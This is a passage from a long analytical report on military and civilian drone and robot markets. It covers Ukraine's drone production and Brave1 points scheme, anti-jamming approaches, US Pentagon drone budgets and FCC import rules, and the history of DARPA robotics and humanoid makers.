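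The amateurs' share of total output is uncertain. Of the 3 million FPV drones the minister counted for 2025, the state procurement agency supplied 2.4 million and an online ordering system supplied 200,000. That leaves at most 400,000, or 13 per cent, for volunteers and all other channels, although drones handed directly to friends at the front may not appear in any count.

Soldiers also repair drones, change the radios and adapt shop-bought models in workshops near the front. In *Drones*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) says widely available Chinese components make this possible. The designs are often modular, so the same basic aircraft can attack, carry supplies or relay radio signals.

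To bring some order to the drone supply, Ukraine began requiring suppliers in December 2024 to have a certificate showing that their drones met technical standards. OSW reports that this slowed deliveries and created new openings for corruption. When the online ordering system, DOT-Chain Defence, started in mid-2025, only a dozen or so manufacturers had permission to sell FPVs through it. People with basic tools could still build drones, but selling them to the armed forces through official channels had become harder.

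### Brave1 and the points scheme

Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's programme for developing defence technology. It began by giving grants to start-ups and has supported more than 750 projects with 3.7 billion hryvnias, or nearly $90 million, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinští velitelé objednali za bojové body techniku za 21 miliard* (2026). It also tests products in combat conditions and runs Brave1 Market, an online catalogue that listed over 1,100 items by August 2026.

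Since August 2025 units have been able to pay in this market with points they earn in battle:

1. A unit carries out a mission and uploads the evidence, usually a video, to Delta, the military's digital map and messaging system.
2. Officials verify the result and award points. Hits on soldiers and equipment count, as do reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuations by robot.
3. The unit chooses what it wants from the catalogue and orders it from the manufacturer.
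4. The state pays. By mid-2026 items in stock arrived in seven to nine days on average.

The National Guard's 1.7 million points were equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 each, in November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026).

The government can change what units try to do by changing how many points it awards for each result. In late 2025 it raised the points for killing or severely wounding a soldier, and the defence minister credited this change with a record number of such casualties in March 2026, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). By then about 95 per cent of drone units had joined the points scheme.

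Manufacturers can see how their product ranks and which units use it most. A small company with a good drone can therefore find customers without knowing anyone in the ministry, much as in the US Air Force's open competitions. One weakness of the scheme is that units that score well get better equipment, which helps them score again, while a unit holding a quiet stretch of front has less to film.

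Most drones still reach the front outside the Brave1 Market. Units ordered over 590,000 through it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026). If Ukraine is making 7 million a year, that is about a tenth of the supply. Central contracts came to about $8 billion in the first half of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026), compared with roughly $1 billion of orders in the market's whole first year.

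### Jamming and the answers to it

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, and a jammer drowns out that link with noise. Jamming works best near the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot and the jammer transmit at equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from the jammer, the jammer is 100 times closer and its signal is 10,000 times stronger. Real equipment and terrain change the numbers, but the pilot tends to lose control in the last few hundred metres.

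Russia placed thousands of jammers along the front, covering many of the frequencies that drones used. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of all drones on both sides in 2024. Jamming reached this level about a year after FPV drones became a major weapon in 2023.

One answer to jamming was to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies. The thread carries a sharp picture to the pilot and cannot be jammed. The drone can also fly behind hills or inside buildings, where a radio signal would fade. But it costs more, needs a bigger battery, turns less easily and carries a smaller explosive. Soviet engineers had already used cable guidance for an anti-tank missile in the middle of the last century.

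Ukraine had fibre-optic drones first, in 2023, but dropped them to concentrate on automatic targeting. Russia brought its own to the front in the summer of 2024 and was using them in large numbers by early 2025, about six months later. The drones helped Russia push Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region. Ukraine tested new models in March 2025 and delivered the first in April, nine or ten months after the Russian ones appeared. Most of that delay came from Ukraine's decision to focus on automatic targeting, since its engineers already knew how to build fibre-optic drones.

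The other solution was to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and onboard software follows it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. This took much longer to develop than the cable. In October 2025, OSW judged that the technology still needed work before wide use, because the video was often too poor and the software could not reliably steer at a weak point on a tank. Ukraine probably used it in part during its attack on Russian bomber bases in mid-2025. A person still decided whether to strike, though OSW expected that to change.

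The points scheme may help here because every verified strike adds a video to a government collection that Ukraine and its partners use to train AI models. The ministry holds the recordings, so it decides whether Ukrainian companies can reuse what they learn from them in civilian products, as Chinese companies did with police video.

A jammer can't stop a drone controlled through a cable, so both armies have turned to physical defences, including nets over supply roads. By 2026, Ukrainian units were ordering interceptors, which are drones that attack other drones, more often than any other product on Brave1 Market.

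### Robots on the ground

Aerial drones also created demand for ground robots. By September 2026, drones could hit almost anything that moved within 20 kilometres of the front, which made it too dangerous to deliver food and ammunition by truck. Ukrainian units began sending small remotely driven vehicles instead, typically carrying 200 to 300 kilograms.

Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The number rose every month, doubling about every four and a half months, and totalled about 171,000 over the ten months. Most missions were simple deliveries, but Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear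 mines, launch drones and attack. Units earn points for each successful mission, which gives them a reason to log every one.

Ukraine's armed forces received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). By August 2026 the ministry had signed contracts for another 22,000 (Censor.NET, *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones*, 2026). *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (News Anyway, 2026) gives 25,000 for the first half of the year, but the ministry's lower figure is safer. President Zelensky wants 50,000 produced in 2026. In April he announced that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry, apparently for the first time in the war.

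With tens of thousands of robots on order and about 31,000 missions a month, the average robot can't be making many trips. Some have probably not arrived yet, and many do not survive long. Russia loses ground robots too, though it is hard to say how many. In November, Ukraine claimed to have hit over 4,000 of them in 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that this contradicts the Ukrainian General Staff's count of only 3,213 since 2022.

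Ground robots could matter more to civilians than FPV drones do. A vehicle that can carry 250 kilograms across a muddy, cratered field would also be useful on a farm or after an earthquake. But a farmer would need it to last longer than the few trips a soldier will accept.

### What civilians gained and lost

Many Ukrainians now know how to build, repair and fly drones. The country also has hundreds of new companies and factories that can make millions of aircraft a year. Very little of this existed before 2022.

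Over the same period, civilians in Ukraine lost the freedom to fly drones. The country closed its airspace to civil aviation on the first day of the full-scale invasion, and under martial law anyone who wants to fly a drone, including a farmer spraying a field, needs permission from the military. This is because soldiers who hear a drone overhead can't tell whose it is. Ukraine is now one of the hardest places to fly a drone for fun, although perhaps more people build them there than anywhere else.

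There is little evidence that the wartime technology is returning to civilian use. Mine clearance is the most natural candidate, because so much Ukrainian land is mined. Army robots already clear mines at the front, and charities survey minefields with camera drones. But mine-clearance groups started using camera drones in other countries before 2022, so the idea didn't come from the war.

Farm drones are even weaker evidence of a military spin-off, because ordinary commercial demand built that market without any help from the war. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, claimed in late 2024 that farmers were using 400,000 of its agricultural drones worldwide. Tollast cautions against taking this figure at face value, but he also cites an estimate of 251,000 farm drones in China alone.

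The companies have mostly looked for new customers among foreign armies. Ukraine was cautious about letting them export, partly because the public disliked the idea of companies profiting from arms sales abroad during a war, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Some firms opened plants in countries such as Slovakia instead. The government issued its first export licence for finished combat drones in July 2026, for a sale to the US Army. Export restrictions have little direct effect on civilian buyers, but they leave the companies dependent on one customer, whose orders could fall sharply when the war ends. In long-run American data on defence research, a rise in private spending later reversed, which gives some reason to worry about what the companies would do then.

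Ukraine depends on China for small drones and their parts. Of the drones weighing up to 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024, 98 per cent were Chinese, nearly 600,000 aircraft in all. About 90 per cent of the fibre-optic thread on the market is Chinese, as are many of the motors, batteries and cameras. The imports show that Ukraine has only partly localised the production of components, although the National Security and Defense Council writes that it has done so. Tollast reports that China has begun to limit or closely check Ukraine's access to some materials, such as the magnets in motors. OSW is less worried, because most of the goods arrive through other countries. China would have to cut off nearly everyone to stop that trade. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine, for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024.

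### Answers to the four questions

Small drones already existed and were cheap before the war, because of hobbyists and DJI's customers rather than military demand. The war sped up the development of fibre-optic control, automatic targeting and interceptors, and it probably brought cheap ground robots forward by several years. A civilian programme with the same billions in funding could have produced a good delivery robot, but would have had little reason to make a drone that resists jamming.

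Control of small drones in Ukraine is split between two governments and many small manufacturers, though no one controls the basic design. The Ukrainian state decides who may fly them, pays for nearly everything, certifies the models and licenses exports. Chinese suppliers and the Chinese government control most of the parts.

Civilians could use small drones years before the army wanted them in large numbers, but in Ukraine they largely lost that access in 2022. They did gain the ability to make drones, and amateurs used parts from the internet to build a working weapon for a modern army. Civilians can also read and change the flight software, though not the chips it runs on.

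Cheap civilian parts and published software allowed many people to make small drones, and their help was needed because the state at first failed to supply its own troops. The government then bought from many small firms because it needed large numbers of drones quickly. At the same time, it restricted flying by law, which worked well enough even with drones so common, because a drone in the air is easy to notice. The argument that capability will spread is therefore right about making small drones but much weaker about using them, since a government at war could withdraw permission to fly in a day.

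## The American drone programme of 2025 and 2026

The United States wants cheap drones like the millions Ukraine builds, but without Chinese parts. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $53.6 billion for uncrewed systems and defences against them, and the government has stopped approving most new foreign drones for sale to anyone in the country. If military demand is crowding civilians out of robotics, the effect should be visible in the American drone market.

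So far the orders have been much smaller than the request. The new trade rules have hurt civilians more than the Pentagon's purchases have, although the government justifies those rules partly by citing military needs.

### The money requested

The Pentagon has folded its Replicator programme, begun in 2023, into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Task & Purpose reports that the group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon wants $53.6 billion for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026.

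The request is 237 times the 2026 figure, but it covers more spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts" for the first time, including training and maintenance. The 2026 figure covers one office and leaves out what the Army, Navy and Air Force spent on their own drones, so the real growth is unknown. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money, an average of about $10.7 billion a year if it took all five.

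Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives this breakdown:

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Countering drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would go directly to buying uncrewed systems. The Pentagon plans to spend heavily in the first years, then cut back to a level that keeps factories running without overproducing. That is better than a sudden stop, but suppliers would still face a boom followed by a decline, much like the one Fieldhouse and Mertens found in defence research.

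### The money granted

By early December 2026, Congress had granted none of the $53.6 billion requested for drones. The administration had put $350 billion of its defence request into a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. MeriTalk places the whole drone request in that bill. A law firm's analysis, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), lists it among the programmes that depend partly or mainly on reconciliation.

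In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio describes this as separate from the $53.6 billion requested for drones, but adds that the budget request does not establish whether it is the same money. It probably is, and Hegseth was probably rounding. By MeriTalk's figures, the reconciliation request includes $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomous systems, of which $53.6 billion is for drones and $46 billion is for government-owned AI infrastructure. That leaves less than $3 billion, so a second $50 billion for drones would have to be in another part of the bill.

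The bill has little chance of passing. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end, with Democrats due to take over both chambers in January. Pentagon officials had apparently expected this. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in October they were already working on a total defence budget closer to $1.1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion President Trump wanted.

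The Senate appropriators, who write the annual spending bills, have proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for a counter-drone task force. The total is 12 per cent of the request, but the group's $3 billion is 13 times its 2026 budget. If Congress instead passes a full-year stopgap, which the law firm considers a distinct possibility, spending would generally stay near the 2026 level.

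The Pentagon could also move money from other weapons. Its chief technologist, Emil Michael, said in June that if reconciliation failed, it would consider sacrificing some expensive traditional systems to protect drones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He admitted that it would still buy fewer drones and move more slowly.

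This uncertainty also affects civilians, because a company that does not know whether the Pentagon will spend $3 billion or $50 billion may delay building a motor factory.

### One buyer for every service

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots across all the armed services. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have some of the powers of a separate service, such as the Army or Navy. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The leaders want to agree on proposals with Congress by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027.

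Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this type, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support there as doubtful. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money is also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

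The main question for civilians is how a single large buyer would affect the market. Several services buying separately may choose several designs, but a single command could choose one battery or motor for all of them, which would make lock-in like that seen with reactors more likely.

### Orders and late deliveries

The Pentagon buys small attack drones through a programme called Drone Dominance. Companies compete in trials known as Gauntlets, and the best receive orders. The first Gauntlet ended in March 2026 with 11 winners, who were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

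The winners of Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 were late delivering their drones. By 25 August they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, or 60 per cent, and only three companies had finished, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Ukraine plans to produce more than 13,440 drones in an average day. The Pentagon had also not formally accepted any drones from three of the companies, including one that had delivered its full order.

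Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems that comply with the American ban on Chinese components in military drones. The evidence is circumstantial, because inspections may have caused some of the delay, and one company that had apparently delivered nothing had only recently replaced another. But most of the companies had stopped after delivering around half their orders, which suggests a common problem.

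The number of drones was small by world standards. At four motors each, 22,320 drones need about 89,000 motors, but even that many can be hard to find under the ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that makers worldwide sell 10 million suitable motors a year and supply responds slowly. By the price formula, the order would raise the price by only about 1 per cent. If just 400,000 of those motors comply with the ban, the same order would raise their price by about 28 per cent. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones with ordinary Chinese parts, so the shortage clearly comes from the ban as well as from the orders.

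This order would therefore hardly affect civilians who can use Chinese motors, but it would affect American companies that sell inspection drones to the government, because they need the same compliant parts. Suppliers may also prefer a customer who orders thousands of motors to one who needs 50. Neros, the first winner to finish, had already specialised in mass-producing FPV drones, and the Pentagon gave it an extra order for 2,000.

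The Pentagon expected the shortage, and Roblin explains that it designed the contracts to cause one. A visible lack of parts should persuade companies to build more factories, just as the Minuteman orders persuaded them to build chip factories. Some suppliers already exist. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counted 17 American companies making flight-control hardware and software, and 135 companies in the government's catalogue of approved component makers. It describes these counts as approximate, partly because many companies certify their own compliance, and they do not show how much each company can make. The Pentagon recently closed a loophole that had allowed Chinese motors in approved drones, so demand for non-Chinese motors should rise further.

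When the Pentagon announced the programme in December 2025, it planned to pay about $5,000 a drone in the first phase and $2,300 in the last, expecting prices to fall as production grew. If prices fall 20 per cent with each doubling of production, reaching $2,300 would take about three and a half doublings, so makers would need to produce roughly 11 times as many drones as in the first phase. Even $2,300 is several times what Ukraine pays. Roblin, however, thinks American companies can already build FPV drones at prices approaching Ukrainian ones.

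Orders are growing, but not yet as fast as Hegseth wants. He told an Army convention in October that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and later millions. According to Defense Daily, the company that placed fourth for long-range drones in the second Gauntlet won an order for 5,000. If Hegseth gets millions of drones before the new factories open, others who need compliant parts will be affected much more than they were in 2026.

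### Magnets

Some shortages start earlier in the supply chain, with the metals in motors. Most drone and robot motors use permanent magnets made with two rare earth elements, neodymium and praseodymium. China produces 90 per cent of the world's rare earth metals and magnets. Scripps News reports that American factories can currently get some of these magnets only from China, and that the American government wants China to guarantee long-term export licences. The American government has also bought stakes in American mining companies and guaranteed them a minimum price for ten years.

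Researchers led by Anthony Ku at Princeton University estimated how much material a large drone and robot industry would need. They compared 2024 consumption of 18 materials with the needs of factories making 1 million or 10 million machines a year. The journalist Oxford (2026) reports in *Princeton Study Maps Raw Material Risks as Drone and Robot Output Scales* that any problems with most of the materials would be manageable in both cases. Carbon fibre and magnesium could become scarce, but makers can often replace them with aluminium.

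The largest risk was neodymium-praseodymium. Making a million large robots a year could raise American demand for it by 20 per cent above the 2024 level, and making 10 million would raise it by 200 per cent if the amount per robot stayed the same. Each humanoid robot uses more than a drone because it needs more powerful motors. The effect on world demand would be much smaller, since China makes most of the world's magnets.

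Today's trouble with magnets comes from having one main supplier, whose government can refuse an export licence. American robot makers would face that risk even if the Pentagon bought nothing. Military orders are nowhere near a million large robots, so they cannot explain the trouble.

The researchers recommend designing robots and drones so that recyclers can take them apart, since drones typically last three to five years and humanoids five to ten. This would not help much with military drones that explode on their first flight, because their magnets are scattered across a battlefield. A million such attack drones a year would need a million new sets of motors.

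### The rules on foreign drones

Almost every product that emits radio waves needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and listed equipment generally cannot get this approval. The list used to name particular companies, such as Huawei. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, after the Pentagon determined that they posed a security risk.

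The components include motors, batteries, cameras, flight controllers, radios and ground stations if they are designed mainly for drones, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. The rule applies to every foreign country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that lawyers widely understand China to be the target.

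Owners can still fly the drones they had before the FCC changed its rules, and shops can still import and sell models the FCC had already approved. But any new version needs a new approval, so the range of models on sale will shrink as old ones go out of production.

There are several exemptions:

- Toy drones weighing up to 150 grams, if they stay below 300 feet and have no wifi or mobile connection.
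- Drones and parts on the Pentagon's Blue List of vetted products, until 1 January 2028. In June 2026 the list had 67 complete drones.
- Products with enough American content to count as domestic under government purchasing rules, also until 1 January 2028.
- Products with a conditional approval from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. The maker has to disclose its ownership and suppliers and commit to moving production to the United States.
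- Imports for the federal government's own use or for commercial testing and product development, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).

The government does grant conditional approvals. In October the FCC exempted a drone and docking station from Dronus, some radio routers for robots, and a robotic floor cleaner from Matic Robots, according to ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval*. The floor cleaner needed permission because the FCC had extended the Covered List to advanced robots in July. Only the Pentagon can approve products in that category, so it now decides whether some household robots can go on sale. Dreid's *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (2026) reports that the FCC added more exemptions in November.

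The government then added tariffs. Since 3 September 2026 importers have paid an extra 100 per cent on drones over 25 kilograms, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations and some components. They pay an extra 25 per cent on smaller drones without thermal cameras, and will pay the same on a further group of components from February 2027. The rate is at most 15 per cent for products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and 10 per cent for those from the United Kingdom, but only if practically all the hardware and software comes from those places or the United States. A British drone with a Chinese flight controller might not qualify for the lower rate.

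The FCC has proposed going further by ending imports and sales of foreign drones that count as "military-grade", including models it has already approved. Its definition covers many civilian machines, because it includes any drone that weighs 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more at take-off, has a thermal camera, or uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A separate proposal would stop sales of existing products from nine companies, including XAG, a large Chinese maker of farm drones. Neither proposal would stop people from flying drones they already own.

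### Farmers, rescuers, small firms and hobbyists

The drones that farmers and rescue services need most face the highest tariffs because they share features with military drones. Crop sprayers are heavy, and search teams need drones with thermal cameras to find people in the dark.

| Foreign drone | Standard extra tariff | Sales banned under the "military-grade" proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Crop sprayer over 25 kg | 100% | Yes |
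| Rescue drone with a thermal camera | 100% | Yes |
| Survey drone under 25 kg with lidar | 25% | Yes |
| Ordinary camera drone under 25 kg | 25% | No |

The tariff would add $15,000 to the cost of importing a crop-spraying drone declared at $15,000, and $200 to that of an ordinary camera drone declared at $800. Buyers may not pay the full increase at once, since shops can sell older stock first and manufacturers may accept a lower profit. The government has excluded certain parts for heavy farm drones from the tariff, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs On Drones And Their Parts*. This may help farmers who need repairs and companies that assemble sprayers in the United States, but it does little for farmers who want a complete foreign machine.

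In 2023 Florida barred its public agencies from using Chinese drones. Police officers and firefighters complained that the approved replacements were more expensive and less reliable, and the state set aside $25 million to help agencies replace their fleets. The case shows the problems that can follow when a government bans cheap drones before there is a good substitute, though Florida's ban was harsher than the FCC's current rule because it was sudden and covered drones already in use. American drones may also have improved since then.

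A small company can keep using the drones it owns but may struggle to replace them, for example if it wants thermal cameras or lidar, as inspection companies often do. It also cannot use drones from listed foreign manufacturers on federal contracts, however old the drones are. Small manufacturers are at a disadvantage too, because a start-up with one good flight controller probably can't promise to build an American factory in exchange for a conditional approval, as a large foreign company can.

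Hobbyists who fly ordinary camera drones face the lower tariff and a shrinking choice of models. In May 2025, seven months before the FCC changed its Covered List, DJI launched its Mavic 4 Pro but did not sell it in the United States. Hobbyists who build their own drones may lose more in the long run, because the rules also cover parts. They can still download Betaflight, but they need a flight controller to run it on. Since October, new rules have also blocked any new device that contains certain chips or circuit boards from companies named on the Covered List, wherever the device is made.

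### The case for the restrictions

The government gives two main security reasons, the first of which is dependence on foreign drones. Reuters' *Trump administration to impose tariffs on drone imports, White House says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary found the country "too reliant" on them and its own industry too small to meet security needs. The evidence for this is good. American companies could not deliver 22,320 small drones on time, and China has begun to limit Ukraine's access to some drone materials. A country that discovers its dependence during a war cannot build a motor industry in a few weeks.

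The second reason is that a foreign drone could leak data or let someone interfere with it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Bolsters National Security and Strengthens U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) mentions cybersecurity vulnerabilities in foreign components. This is a serious concern for a drone that inspects power stations and much less of one for a drone that sprays soybeans, but the rules apply to both. They also apply to drones from allies, which would be hard to justify if Chinese spying were the only worry.

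The government may also be willing to give up some of this security. According to Scripps News, Washington has quietly offered to extend waivers for Chinese consumer drones if China keeps supplying magnets. The deal would make sense if American factories need the magnets more urgently than the country needs to get rid of the drones. But what American hobbyists can buy would then depend partly on how many magnets the Pentagon's suppliers need.

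Supporters of the restrictions expect civilians to benefit eventually. They expect American companies, protected from Chinese competition and supported by military orders, to build factories, learn to make parts more cheaply and then sell good drones to everyone. The tariff proclamation encourages this by letting companies import drones and parts without the new duties while they build an American plant, as long as construction begins by 20 January 2029. In August 2026 the government also loosened its main national security export controls, which now apply only to drones that can fly for at least three hours, instead of 30 minutes. This lets American makers sell more drones abroad and spread their costs.

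The history of chips gives this argument some support, but American chipmakers led the world and soon had to compete for civilian customers. American drone makers are starting behind a cheaper rival, and the tariffs reduce the pressure to catch up. A single-use FPV drone is also a poor basis for a farm sprayer that has to work for years, so civilians are more likely to benefit from shared parts, such as motors and batteries, than from the finished drones.

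Civilians already pay the tariffs, while the factories may take several years and depend on money that Congress has not granted. If military orders are smaller than expected, civilians could end up paying to protect an industry that never grows large enough to offer them low prices.

### Answers to the four questions

Military demand from the programme has not yet sped up the development of much new technology, since the drones resemble those Ukraine was already using. The orders may lead American factories for motors, batteries and flight controllers to open several years earlier than they otherwise would have. The government could have achieved the same by subsidising civilian drones, though Congress would probably have been less willing to pay for that.

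The Chinese and American governments have most of the control over the supply of drones in the United States. China can restrict magnets and many of the parts. The FCC decides which drones can go on sale, but it acts on the findings of the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which gives the armed forces a large say in what civilians can buy. The government has not created a monopoly, because American companies are free to make and sell drones if they can find parts.

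Civilians had these drones before the Pentagon wanted them in large numbers, and so far they have kept most of that access. They can still fly the drones they own and buy older models, usually at a higher price. They can no longer get most new foreign models unless an exemption applies. Making drones has become harder for anyone who relies on imported parts, but the published flight software is still free to use and change.

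Trade and product rules explain most of the loss of civilian access. They affect every buyer, and would continue to do so even if the Pentagon cancelled its orders. Military orders also strained the supply of compliant parts, and American companies that need those parts probably waited longer or paid more. But this shortage affected a small section of the market, and it should ease as new factories open.

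The two causes could soon become harder to separate. As the rules push civilian buyers away from Chinese parts, more of them will need the same compliant motors and batteries as the Pentagon. A large military order would then raise prices for farmers and students too. The orders of 2026 were probably too small to have that effect.

The example of drones therefore supports part of the argument for military control. Restrictions justified on military grounds have reduced civilian access to a technology that was already cheap and common. But worries about Chinese drones predate the Drone Dominance programme, and some restrictions would probably have come without it.

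## Walking and humanoid robots

Makers shipped around 20,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost all of them Chinese, and very few went to armies. Twenty years earlier, American researchers who wanted to build machines that could walk, or drive themselves across a desert, depended heavily on Pentagon money. Civilian buyers created the market for mobile robots, although armed forces paid for some of the hardest early work on them.

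### The driverless races

In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The Pentagon had to meet Congress's 2015 target for uncrewed combat vehicles, and DARPA hoped a $1 million prize would attract people who did not normally work for the military. The vehicles had to drive a 142-mile course without remote control. None of the 15 finalists completed it. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went furthest, getting stuck after about seven miles.

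Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course in October 2005. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours, ahead of two from Carnegie Mellon. The third race, in November 2007, covered 60 miles of streets on a closed air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules while sharing the roads with human drivers and each other. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

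DARPA paid only $5.5 million in prizes for all three races, although it also gave some teams research money. Google then hired Stanford's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, and Carnegie Mellon's technical director, Chris Urmson, for a project that began in 2009 and became the robotaxi company Waymo. David Hall, who entered the 2005 race, later sold a spinning laser scanner that most of the 2007 finishers carried.

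By 2015 the army still did not have large numbers of driverless combat vehicles. Driverless taxis were an easier problem because a taxi company can map a city in advance, keep its cars off the roads in bad weather and send someone to fetch a stranded car, and its cars do not have to operate under fire.

### The robot mule

Boston Dynamics, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, built walking machines with DARPA's money. Its BigDog robot of 2005 could keep its balance on ice and recover from a kick. DARPA then gave the company a contract worth about $32 million for a larger version, meant to follow soldiers on foot, carry 400 pounds (about 180 kilograms) for 20 miles and run for a day without refuelling.

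US Marines tried the machine in Hawaii in 2014, and the Marine Corps shelved it at the end of 2015. It could cross rough ground, but its petrol engine was loud enough to give away a patrol's position. Marines also found it hard to repair and to fit into their normal way of working. Boston Dynamics had a quieter electric robot, Spot, but it could carry only about 40 pounds.

Designers had to choose between strong but noisy petrol engines and quieter but weaker battery power. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours and a kilogram of good battery about 250. Even if an engine wastes four-fifths of the petrol's energy, it gets roughly ten times as much work from each kilogram as a battery can supply.

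Ukraine's wheeled and tracked ground robots now do much of what the Marines wanted from the mule. They cannot climb everything a mule could, but they are cheap enough that losing them is acceptable.

### The Robotics Challenge

In 2011, radiation kept workers from reaching the valves that might have prevented explosions at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. DARPA responded with a contest for disaster robots, and 23 teams came to the final in California in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. DARPA deliberately interrupted the radio link to the operators, so the robots sometimes had to act on their own.

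Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes, partly because its robot could kneel and roll on wheels. Many of the other robots fell. Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics had built for DARPA.

Many of the people involved in the contest moved into civilian robotics. Its organiser, Gill Pratt, went to run a research institute for Toyota, and engineers who had worked on NASA's entry helped found Apptronik, which makes humanoids for factories. Google had bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and did not want further military contracts. Boston Dynamics later passed to SoftBank and then to Hyundai, and in 2020 it put Spot on general sale for $74,500, mainly for inspecting industrial sites.

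Warehouse robots had a separate, more commercial origin. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003 with private investment, made low wheeled machines that carry shelves to human packers. Amazon bought it for $775 million in 2012 and had a million robots in its warehouses by 2025. Warehouses have flat floors, reliable wifi and plenty of sockets, so the robots don't need legs.

### Who makes humanoids now

Companies returned to humanoids in the 2020s because AI had become better at controlling them and their parts had become cheap. Research firms disagree about how many humanoids companies have shipped. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 (Ngo, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, 2026), while IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY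 in H1 2026*, 2026), while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (TechNode, *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026).

| Maker (all Chinese) | 2025, Omdia | 2025, IDC | First half of 2026, Smart Analytics | First half of 2026, Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | about 5,200 | 8,400 | 9,700 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | no figure | 5,900 | over 7,000 |
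| Galbot | no figure | no figure | no figure | over 1,100 |
| UBTECH | 1,000 | no figure | no figure | about 1,000 |
| Leju | no figure | no figure | no figure | 650 |
| **World total** | about 13,000 | about 18,000 | 19,100 | over 22,000 |

Omdia and IDC give almost the same figure for AgiBot, so the gap between their totals must come from other makers. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, well above Omdia's figure for the company.

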